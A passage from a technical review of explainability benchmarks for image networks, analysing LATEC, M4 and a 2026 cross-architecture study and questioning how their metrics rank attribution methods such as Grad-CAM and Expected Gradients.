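Errors in constructed tests are generally more informative than successes. A method that marks a region that cannot affect the output could make the same error on photographs, unless the cause is specific to the test's construction, as Grad-CAM's averaging partly is. A method that passes may still fail on a photograph, whose shapes, textures and background interact in ways that a few spheres on a grey surface do not. CLEVR-XAI deliberately excludes informative backgrounds, so it cannot measure how well a method reveals a network's reliance on the background.

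Another limitation is that the mosaic and disconnection studies all used convolutional networks. Cutting the connections between photographs would be harder in a vision transformer because of self-attention. Rao and colleagues list transformers as future work in their extended study.

The constructed tests also disagree with one another. Grad-CAM is among the best methods on mosaics but marks the wrong photograph on DiFull, while Integrated Gradients does poorly on mosaics but marks the right photograph on DiFull. Much of this disagreement comes from the layer at which each method is applied and how negative scores are treated. Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion test provides a check on ordinary photographs. It adds up the signed scores in large patches, which lets noise cancel much as blurring does. Integrated Gradients roughly matched Grad-CAM on this test, even with each method applied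 at its usual layer. The near-random Focus scores of Integrated Gradients therefore seem to result more from discarding negative values than from failing to find the right part of the image.

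## A benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics

Most of the experiments so far each used a few metrics and their own selection of methods, so their rankings are hard to combine. Klein and colleagues compared 18 earlier studies and found gaps and contradictions, including opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 metrics to 17 methods on the same networks and data.

### What LATEC covers

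LATEC uses three kinds of data, with three datasets and three networks for each. The last network in every row is a transformer.

| Data | Datasets | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, OCT (retina scans), RESISC45 (remote-sensing photographs) | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, DeiT |
| Volumes | 3D scans of adrenal glands, organs and blood vessels | 3D ResNet-18, 3D EfficientNet-B0, Simple3DFormer |
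| Point clouds | CoMA (faces), ModelNet40 and ShapeNet (objects) | PointNet, DGCNN, PC Transformer |

A point cloud is a set of points in space, here 1,024, that trace the surface of an object.

Fourteen of the 17 methods don't depend on attention. Most of them appear in earlier sections, and DeepLIFT SHAP is another name for DeepSHAP. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. ScoreCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by its effect on the class score instead of by gradients. The other three methods work only on transformers: raw attention from the last block, attention rollout, and LRP Attention, which filters the attention weights by their relevance to the chosen class before combining the layers.

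Each image or volume dataset therefore has 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairs of method and network. Klein and colleagues did not adapt Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM (the CAM methods) to point clouds, so each point cloud dataset has 11 + 11 + 14 = 36 pairs. With three datasets for each data type, there are 135 + 135 + 108 = 378 cases, and 20 metrics give 7,560 combinations. Each combination is scored on 50 examples, which makes 378,000 scores in all.

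Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity. Four of them are new here:

- **IROF** is a removal test that takes out irregular regions of similar colour instead of single pixels or squares.
- **Monotonicity Correlation** compares the absolute scores in a map with how uncertain the class probability becomes when parts of the image are replaced.
- **Sufficiency** is the chance that images with similar heatmaps also have the same predicted class. It has nothing in common with the removal metric of the same name that Shanklin and colleagues analysed.
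- **Continuity** shifts the image sideways in steps and tests how smoothly the map follows.

For many of these, Klein and colleagues built on the code in Quantus, an open-source Python library that Hedström, Weber and colleagues introduced to make evaluations easier to reproduce (*Quantus*, 2023). According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the library has more than 35 metrics in six categories. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists these categories as faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. Researchers still extend Quantus. For example, *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a measure called QGE. LATEC leaves out three of the six categories: localization, randomization and axiomatic metrics.

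### From scores to ranks

LATEC ranks the methods on each metric by their median scores, averaged over networks and datasets. Klein and colleagues then average each method's ranks over all the metrics for one criterion and report the standard deviation of those ranks as a measure of disagreement among the metrics.

Before taking the median, they scale the scores to between 0 and 1, and their appendices describe this step in two ways. One says that they scaled the 50 scores of each combination separately. Each combination includes the method, so this would erase the difference that the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, if one method has deletion areas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three images and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the methods tie. The other says that they scaled the scores by metric and dataset, which would give the two methods medians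 of 0.17 and 0.83. Presumably they did the latter.

The attention methods' averages also come from one network per kind of data, while those of the other methods come from three.

### Whether the metrics agree

If the faithfulness metrics all measured the same thing, they would give a method similar ranks. If they assigned ranks to $n$ methods at random, the ranks would have a standard deviation of

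$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}},$$

which is 4.0 for 14 methods and 4.9 for 17. On ResNet-50, with its 14 methods, the average standard deviation was 3.35 for the faithfulness metrics and 3.19 for the stability metrics. That is less than random, but not by much. The figures for the other two image networks and the three image datasets were similar, so no particular choice of network or data seems to cause the disagreement.

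How often the metrics agree on a method's rank depends on the method. For each method, network and dataset, Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares how spread out two sets of numbers are, to check whether the metrics' ranks were closer together than random ranks would be. The table shows the share of image cases that passed. At their threshold, random ranks would pass about 10% of the time.

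| Method | Faithfulness metrics agree | Stability metrics agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 100% | 33% |
| Kernel SHAP | 78% | 100% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% | 89% |
| Gradient | 67% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% | 44% |
| Integrated Gradients | 33% | 11% |
| DeepLIFT | 22% | 0% |
| Input×Gradient | 22% | 0% |
| LRP Attention | 17% | 45% |
| ScoreCAM | 11% | 22% |
| Occlusion | 0% | 33% |

High agreement among the metrics does not mean that a method ranks well. The metrics agree on Kernel SHAP because nearly all of them rank it near the bottom, and ranks at either end of a list have less room to vary. The three complexity metrics, which Klein and colleagues trust least, agreed in every case. Because they make up 3 of the 20 metrics, they add 15 percentage points to every method's agreement figure. That is more than half of the agreement of about 27% that Klein and colleagues report for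 occlusion, Input×Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT when they combine all three criteria.

### What an average hides

The following table shows how six of the methods ranked among all 17 on the image data.

| Faithfulness metric | DeepLIFT SHAP | Expected Gradients | Integrated Gradients | LRP Attention | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 5 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
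| Single-deletion correlation | 6 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Pixel flipping | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Region perturbation | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Insertion | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Deletion | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| IROF | 4 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| ROAD | 9 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Sufficiency | 2 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Infidelity | 12 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
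| **Average rank** | **4.8** | **5.9** | **7.5** | **7.5** | **8.0** | **9.3** |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

LRP Attention has an average rank of 7.5, the same as Integrated Gradients and slightly better than average. It ranks first on three metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. The standard deviation of its ranks is 6.0, larger than the 4.9 for random ranks, so the average is a poor summary of its performance.

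Without Faithfulness Correlation, IROF and sufficiency, LRP Attention has the best average of all 17 methods (4.3), ahead of Expected Gradients (4.9) and DeepLIFT SHAP (5.3). Eight metrics is more than most studies use, and a researcher could defend this selection fairly easily.

The averages also differ less than they seem to. If ranks on the 11 metrics were random and independent, about 95% of the averages would fall between 6.1 and 11.9. Twelve of the 17 methods are inside that range. On images, only DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients are clearly better, while LRP (12.5), Kernel SHAP (14.3) and LIME (14.7) are clearly worse. The range is a rough guide because the metrics are not independent, so the true range is wider.

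### Why the metrics disagree

Klein and colleagues explain this by saying that a metric tends to favour methods that work the way it does. Occlusion covers squares of the image and ranks third on region perturbation, a metric that does the same. It ranks between twelfth and sixteenth on pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which change the image in much finer steps. LATEC's occlusion window is 50 pixels wide, so the map gives little information about how single pixels rank in importance.

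The metrics fall into families. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion tend to rank methods similarly, as do Faithfulness Correlation and single-deletion correlation. ROAD and Monotonicity Correlation, designed to correct faults in these older metrics, are negatively correlated with them. Klein and colleagues attribute ROAD's difference to its more natural way of filling in removed pixels.

Another explanation for ROAD's ranking on images is that it may reflect the smoothness of the maps as much as their faithfulness. Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map usually improves its ROAD score. The three attention methods and the three CAM methods, which produce coarse maps, take the first six places. Integrated Gradients, the gradient, DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation, which score single pixels, take the last six. On volumes, however, five of the six coarse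 methods take the last five places. This might be because LATEC fills volumes with random noise instead of estimates from neighbouring pixels, but it also does this for point clouds, where the attention methods again take the first three places.

Even metrics from the same family can disagree on a method. Pixel flipping and deletion both remove the highest-scoring pixels first, and their rankings of the 17 methods on images have a correlation of 0.75. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion and tenth on pixel flipping. One difference in their settings is that deletion removes 50 pixels at a time, while pixel flipping removes 224.

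Some of the disagreement is noise. Sufficiency needs several images with the same predicted class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 random images would contain about one matching pair. Klein and colleagues say that the metric works well with few classes and hardly at all on ImageNet, but it still counts towards every method's average.

### When similar metrics count several times

Three of the six stability metrics are the relative stability metrics of Agarwal and colleagues, which differ only in what they divide by. On images their rankings are practically identical, with a correlation of 0.995 between relative input stability and relative output stability. The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity also give similar rankings. Averaging all six metrics is therefore closer to averaging three, with one of them counted three times.

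This matters most for methods whose ranks differ between families. Raw attention ranks second on all three relative metrics but ninth, tenth and fourteenth on the other three, and its average rank of 6.5 ties for third place. If each family counts once, raw attention drops to eighth, Grad-CAM moves up to second, and Expected Gradients stays first.

Integrated Gradients is the most stable method on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but ranks between eleventh and thirteenth on the other four stability metrics. The relative metrics may understate its stability, since they exaggerate small changes in scores near zero. On images, methods with sparser maps do tend to have worse relative input stability (the two rankings have a correlation of −0.52). Expected Gradients has the least sparse maps and ranks first on all three relative metrics, but only ninth on the Lipschitz estimate and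 seventh on max-sensitivity.

### How the methods ranked

These are average ranks, so lower is better. A mid-ranked method would average 9 on images and volumes and 7.5 on point clouds.

| Method | Faithfulness: images | Volumes | Point clouds | Stability: images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
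| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LRP Attention | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 7.9 | 8.4 | – | 10.5 | 10.2 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | – | 6.5 | 9.8 | – |
| Attention rollout | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Raw attention | 9.4 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.5 | 11.5 | – | 12.3 | 10.3 | – |
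| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |

The faithfulness figures for volumes appear to contain an error. In the published table, each of the 17 methods has the same rank under Faithfulness Correlation, single-deletion correlation and Monotonicity Correlation, although these three metrics often disagree sharply on images. Counting the repeated ranks only once moves DeepLIFT from fifth place to second and LRP Attention from second to fifth.

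Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier studies had tested it. The recommendation fits images and mostly fits volumes, but on point clouds the method ranks slightly below average for faithfulness and average for stability.

On images, both leading methods average over several reference inputs, while their closest relatives, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, use a single blank one in LATEC. Changing the reference improved Integrated Gradients from 7.5 to 5.9 and DeepLIFT from 7.5 to 4.8. On point clouds, however, both methods did worse with the references than without them, so the references may not explain the image results.

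Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME and Kernel SHAP for images and other high-dimensional data, but the poor results may have a simpler explanation in the benchmark's settings. Both methods rely on randomly masked copies of the input, and LATEC uses only 10. Its grid divides an image into 196 patches, so each method has to estimate 196 coefficients from 10 measurements. With so few samples, two runs on the same image can easily produce different maps, which would also explain the poor stability.

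The good results on point clouds don't fit the argument about dimensions very well, because each of the 1,024 points has its own coefficient. LATEC also switches from lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, to ridge regression, which does not, and this may explain some of the improvement. The benchmark provides very little evidence about how LIME performs with a sensible number of samples.

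Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP all approximate Shapley values, but their ranks are uncorrelated. Klein and colleagues warn against choosing one in the expectation that the others would behave similarly.

All three CAM methods were less faithful on volumes than on images, and Grad-CAM had the largest drop. Their maps are also blockier on volumes, which Klein and colleagues attribute to less precise internal features and to enlarging a coarse grid in three dimensions instead of two. They found that rankings generally carry over between architectures, but list the CAM methods and LRP as exceptions. The general finding conflicts with a 2026 study by Nishankar and colleagues.

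The attention methods are the most stable group on volumes and point clouds, but on images they do well only on the relative metrics. Their faithfulness ranks have some of the largest standard deviations in the benchmark. Klein and colleagues would prefer them to other methods only where stability matters most, and of the three attention methods they favour LRP Attention because it can explain a particular class.

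Klein and colleagues also tested the five top methods with SmoothGrad and VarGrad added and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability, which they describe as contrary to ROAR. The SmoothGrad result does not contradict ROAR, where SmoothGrad did worst and the large gains came from VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. The VarGrad result does differ. On ROAD, the closest of LATEC's metrics to ROAR, VarGrad lowered the score of four of the five methods and SmoothGrad lowered all five. A lower score is better in ROAD's usual form, so averaging across metrics may have hidden a small improvement on this one.

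### Complexity

LATEC's three complexity metrics describe how concentrated a map's scores are. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total absolute score, the metric called complexity is the entropy of the shares,

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and a lower value is better. Sparseness is the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, and is high when a few pixels hold most of the score. Effective complexity counts the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold, 0.01 on images.

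On images, LRP ranks first on all three metrics, DeepLIFT second and Integrated Gradients third. Expected Gradients ranks last on all three, probably because it averages over references. A black pixel scores zero with a single black reference, but Expected Gradients uses 40 samples with varying references, and a pixel would have to match all of them to score zero. Nearly every pixel therefore gets a small share of the total, which raises the entropy and the count and lowers the Gini index.

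The CAM and attention methods also rank as complex: 12.0 for Grad-CAM and 15.7 for attention rollout. Klein and colleagues distrust these results because, as section 1 explained, the formulas ignore whether bright pixels lie together. Take an image of 100 pixels and two maps whose bright pixels all have the same score:

| Map | Sparseness (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Effective complexity (lower is better) |
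|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bright pixels scattered over the image | 0.96 | 1.39 | 4 |
| One bright block of 4 by 4 pixels | 0.84 | 2.77 | 16 |

The scattered map scores best on all three metrics, though most people would find the block simpler. Klein and colleagues suspect the formulas work better on tiny images such as MNIST digits, and call for new metrics or studies with people.

Concentrated maps can also miss important pixels. Klein and colleagues think this happens with LRP, which ranks first for complexity on images but fifteenth for faithfulness.

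### Settings and missing baselines

Klein and colleagues tuned each method's settings by looking at its maps for five examples per dataset. They argue that people use the methods this way in practice, and that tuning on the metrics would have biased the results. But this meant choosing maps that looked convincing, which may not be the accurate ones. On ImageNet, they also tried three settings each for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Most scores did not change significantly, although the amount of noise in Expected Gradients affected its stability and complexity. They did not run this check on LIME or Kernel SHAP, whose settings are the most doubtful.

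They also tuned the metrics, changing the suggested settings before computing any ranks if the scores barely distinguished the methods. That makes a ranking possible, but settings that separate the methods well don't necessarily measure faithfulness well. For max-sensitivity, they drew only 10 random changes to each image, so the estimate would usually miss rare large changes in the heatmap.

LATEC also sets negative scores to zero and rescales every map to treat all methods alike. Discarding the signs hurt the two best methods on Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion test, and rescaling distorts the infidelity metric, which depends on the size of the scores.

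Finally, ranks don't measure absolute quality, since one method would rank first even if all 17 were useless. LATEC has no random map or edge detector to compare with, and Klein and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how faithful any one method is.

### M4

An earlier benchmark does include such baselines. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, tested only faithfulness, but on many more images and networks:

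| | LATEC | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Images, volumes, point clouds | Images, film reviews |
| Image datasets | 3 | 1 (ImageNet) |
| Image networks | 3 | 9 |
| Images scored | 50 per dataset | 5,000 |
| Criteria | Faithfulness, stability, complexity | Faithfulness |
| Baseline maps | None | Constant and random |

Two of its five metrics are removal tests. One removes the most important pixels first, and the other takes the difference between removing them first and removing them last. A third metric is infidelity. The synthetic score measures whether maps highlight the patches that the experimenters painted into the training images to determine the label. The consensus score measures how similar a network's map is to the average of the maps that the same method gives for all the networks. Li and colleagues call that average a pseudo ground truth, but an edge detector would get a perfect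 score because it gives the same map for every network.

These are the results for ResNet-50. Higher is better except for infidelity.

| Map | Most important first | Difference between orders | Consensus | Infidelity | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
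| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM ranks third on the first metric but barely beats random pixels, which a ranking alone would not show. It ranks first on the second metric, where random pixels score almost nothing. Removing random pixels probably lowers the class score just by damaging the image, an effect that the subtraction mostly cancels. The synthetic test cannot distinguish between the three methods because they all find the patches almost perfectly.

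Li and colleagues found as little agreement between metrics as Klein and colleagues did. Across all pairs of method and network, the strongest correlation was −0.59, between infidelity and the consensus score. This negative correlation counts as agreement because low infidelity is good. The two removal tests had a correlation of only 0.29, although one is part of the other.

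## Whether rankings carry over between architectures

Many published rankings come from convolutional networks, so anyone explaining a transformer has to decide whether to trust them. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over from one architecture to another, but Nishankar and colleagues conclude in an August 2026 preprint that they do not. Much of the disagreement comes from two methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

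### Eight networks and one correlation

Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with a pixel-exact outline of each object, and eight backbones with public weights. Besides ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, they tested six networks that combine information across the image in other ways. Swin-B limits attention to local windows, PVT-v2 attends to a smaller copy of the image's features, and MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with transformer layers. EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, which needs less computation and omits the usual softmax step.

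Eleven of the 13 methods run on all eight backbones; attention rollout and AttnLRP run only on ViT-B/16. The rankings of the 11 shared methods on different backbones had an average Spearman correlation of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings average 0, so some of the order carries over. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

These figures describe localization, because the rankings come from the Pointing Game. They don't show whether the most faithful method on ResNet-50 is also the most faithful on a transformer. The study's Friedman tests, which check whether the methods' ranks agree across backbones more than chance would allow, give some idea of that. With $n$ methods and $k$ backbones, and ignoring ties, the test statistic $\chi^2$ converts directly into an average rank correlation:

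$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(n-1) - 1}{k-1}.$$

For the Pointing Game, $\chi^2$ is 34.6, which gives $(3.46-1)/7 = 0.35$, the published value. The same calculation works for the other metrics:

| Metric | $\chi^2$ | Average rank correlation between backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Single-deletion correlation | 22.9 | 0.18 |
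| Faithfulness Correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

Method rankings carry over least well between architectures when they are based on the two faithfulness metrics. However, a noisy metric gives a low correlation even if the true ranking is the same everywhere, so these correlations may be low more because of noise in the metrics than because the methods' true ranking changes.

### A box that is hard to miss

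In this version of the Pointing Game, the brightest pixel only has to land in a box around the object. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points score 0.61. A map with a bright spot fixed at the centre would probably score much higher, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, but the study includes no such control. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92, and a difference of one or two hundredths can change a method's rank.

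Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover an average of 18% of the image, so a map that scores every pixel equally gets 0.18 on average. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad on both measures.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
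| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, so 40% to 49% of the total score lies outside the object. On the six backbones without linear attention, Grad-CAM's average lead over VarGrad shrinks from 0.14 to 0.06. The gap between chance and the best score is about 0.4 on both measures, so a difference in scale does not explain the shrinking lead.

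VarGrad's good results on the outline measure may come partly from its formula. A variance is a squared quantity, and squaring increases the contrast of a map. Suppose an object covers 18% of the image, and its pixels score 3 while all others score 1. The object then holds 40% of the total score. Squaring every score raises that share to 66% without changing the order of the pixels.

Grad-CAM fails on the linear-attention networks by both measures. Its score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance, and the example maps are bright in the corners and background. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information across the whole feature grid, leaving no clear peak at the object. In 20 images, EfficientViT's features varied less from cell to cell than Swin-B's, with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the average compared with 0.56.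 Resolution does not explain the failure, because both networks end in a 7 by 7 grid.

This explanation is incomplete, since ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also exchange information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM does well on both. The study used one standard layer per backbone and did not search for a better one. Klein and colleagues, who also found that CAM methods carry over poorly, recommend averaging maps from several layers, although this makes localization less precise.

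### Grad-CAM++ on a vision transformer

Grad-CAM++ scores 0.97 on the Pointing Game with ResNet-50 but 0.49 with ViT-B/16. Its average max-sensitivity, for which lower is better, rises from 0.19 to 17.2. Plain Grad-CAM also becomes less stable on ViT-B/16, but its average max-sensitivity only reaches 1.94.

Nishankar and colleagues trace the difference to a division. Grad-CAM averages first derivatives over all positions, and noise in them tends to cancel. Grad-CAM++ instead gives each position a weight of

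$$\alpha = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + S\,D_3},$$

where $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the feature map's value at that position, and $S$ is the sum of the feature map over all positions. The weight becomes enormous when the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel. With $D_2 = 1$, the weight is 10 if $S D_3$ is −1.9, 100 if it is −1.99, and −100 if it is −2.01. An invisible change to the image can therefore reverse the weight's sign.

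They argue that global attention makes such cancellations likely, because every patch influences the class score through the same softmax. When attention is limited to local windows, fewer terms interact and the denominator should stay away from zero. The max-sensitivity scores fit this account fairly well. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM have nearly identical scores on Swin-B (0.206 and 0.204), but on MaxViT-S, which has some global attention, they score 1.74 and 0.29.

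However, the study reports no measurements of the denominator, and only ViT-B/16 has an attention step between the layer that supplies the map and the class score. On the other transformers, that layer comes after all the attention steps, so the type of attention cannot directly affect derivatives computed from there on. The explanation is plausible for ViT-B/16, but the instability on MaxViT-S probably has another cause.

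A second run on 100 images shows how misleading the averages can be:

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, mean | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 523 | 12 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 276 | 23,000 | 16 |

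On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ is 67 times less stable than Grad-CAM by the mean (18.1 versus 0.27), but about eight times less stable by the median. A single image contributes five or six points to the mean of 18.1. On EfficientViT-B1, one image produces almost all of Grad-CAM++'s mean of 276, and by the median Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM.

Such extreme values are also a poor measure of how different two maps look. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, two maps of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart. A value of 523 requires scores outside that range or a formula that divides by the size of a nearly blank map. Either way, the value mostly reflects the overall size of the scores, which displays normally rescale. Grad-CAM++ is still a poor choice for ViT-B/16, because its typical map is unstable and 12 of the 100 maps were constant.

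The evidence against plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 is much weaker. Its average max-sensitivity was 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the second run, which used different code. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the software and the choice of layer. A few extreme images also account for most of VarGrad's average of 73.5 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues tentatively attribute these extremes to patches near the edges of Swin's attention windows.

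### Why Faithfulness Correlation found no difference

Faithfulness Correlation tests a map by removing random sets of pixels. Every average in the study lies between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the methods (Friedman test, p = 0.57) and conclude that the metric does not separate them at its standard settings.

The test uses only the methods' ranks on the eight backbones, so on its own it can't distinguish a noisy metric from a ranking that depends on the architecture. Methods that differed clearly on every backbone, but in a different order each time, would give the same result as a noisy metric. Ranking the methods separately on two halves of the images, for one backbone, would distinguish the two cases.

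No experiment has tested whether any of three settings in the study explains why the average correlations are close to zero, so the explanations here are inferences. The first setting, the number of random sets, cannot explain it, even though the study used only 20 per image instead of the software's default of 100. If maps and drops were unrelated, correlations from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The measured standard deviations are between 0.22 and 0.25, so the score for a single image is almost pure noise. But averaging over 1,000 images should reduce that noise to about 0.007, which is low enough to reveal even a weak relationship.

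The size of the sets is a more likely cause. Each contains 224 randomly scattered pixels, or 0.45% of the image. The average object covers about 9,000 pixels, so a set would include about 40 of them, give or take 6. Every set therefore samples object and background in nearly the same proportions, and removing one should have much the same effect as removing another. Hesse and colleagues removed squares of 56 by 56 pixels instead, and measured a correlation of 0.342 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50. Here, Grad-CAM's average on ResNet-50 is 0.016.

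Taking absolute values could also lower the correlation, as it did for Integrated Gradients on Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion test. But Grad-CAM maps have no negative scores, so this can't explain why Grad-CAM's correlation is also near zero.

The single-deletion metric, which removed 448 pixels at a time, distinguished the methods somewhat better. Its p-value was 0.011 and rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics. Scores for individual methods were erratic. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, while the plain gradient had its best result, 0.307, on MaxViT-S.

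### How much eight backbones can show

Nishankar and colleagues ran their experiments with one random seed. Because they tested only eight backbones, two methods' average ranks, on a scale of 1 to 11, must differ by at least 5.34 for the difference to be significant. Smaller differences may be due to chance. On the Pointing Game, SmoothGrad had the best average rank but differed significantly only from the plain gradient and Input×Gradient. They measured max-sensitivity with three changed copies of each image, so if 1% of small changes cause a large jump in the map, the test would miss the jump 97% of the time.

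The backbones also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score falls from 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 (9 million parameters) to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 (24 million). Both use linear attention, so size may explain part of the drop. Nishankar and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, and they draw conclusions only about where methods fail, not about how much.

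The published figures also make it unclear how many images were used. An average Faithfulness Correlation of 0.085 would be fewer than three standard errors from zero with 50 images, but more than 11 with 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with a metric that measures only noise. On PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores end in an even digit, such as 0.62 or 0.88. Scores from 50 images always end in an even digit, while scores from 1,000 should do so about half the time.

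The study reports using 1,000 images for every comparison, so these patterns may have another cause. If some results do come from 50 images, a Pointing Game score of 0.66 has a standard error of nearly 0.07. Many of the ranks would then be due to chance, and the true agreement between architectures might be higher than 0.35.

### Comparing the results with LATEC

For images, Klein and colleagues used only two convolutional networks and one transformer in LATEC. None of these uses linear attention, the mechanism Grad-CAM failed on in the newer study. LATEC also has no localization metric, which is the type of metric the 0.35 is based on. It uses several metrics for each criterion and takes median scores, which reduce the influence of a few extreme images, and both choices tend to make rankings steadier.

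The scores from Nishankar and colleagues make it possible to check how much of the poor transfer comes from the CAM methods, one of the exceptions in LATEC. Removing Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and ranking the remaining nine methods again gives these average correlations:

| Metric | All 11 methods | Without the two CAM methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.67 |
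| Single-deletion correlation | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Without the CAM methods, the Pointing Game correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the lowest that the study highlights, rises from 0.17 to 0.87. The two studies therefore agree much more on localization and stability than their conclusions suggest. Most methods keep roughly the same order across architectures, while the CAM methods change rank. For faithfulness, the correlation stays low even without the CAM methods, and the available metrics are too noisy to show whether the architecture is responsible.

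The newer study cannot test LATEC's other exception, LRP, because standard LRP did not run on the transformers. LATEC used different LRP rules for the two types of network, and its rule for transformers does not preserve the total score from layer to layer. Klein and colleagues think this affected the results, and they recommend LRP Attention for transformers instead.

#### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients has the best average stability rank on images in LATEC, but it is among the least stable methods in the newer study, which calls it GradientSHAP. The table lists the eight methods that both studies tested for stability on all their image networks. The last column averages each method's rank over the eight backbones.

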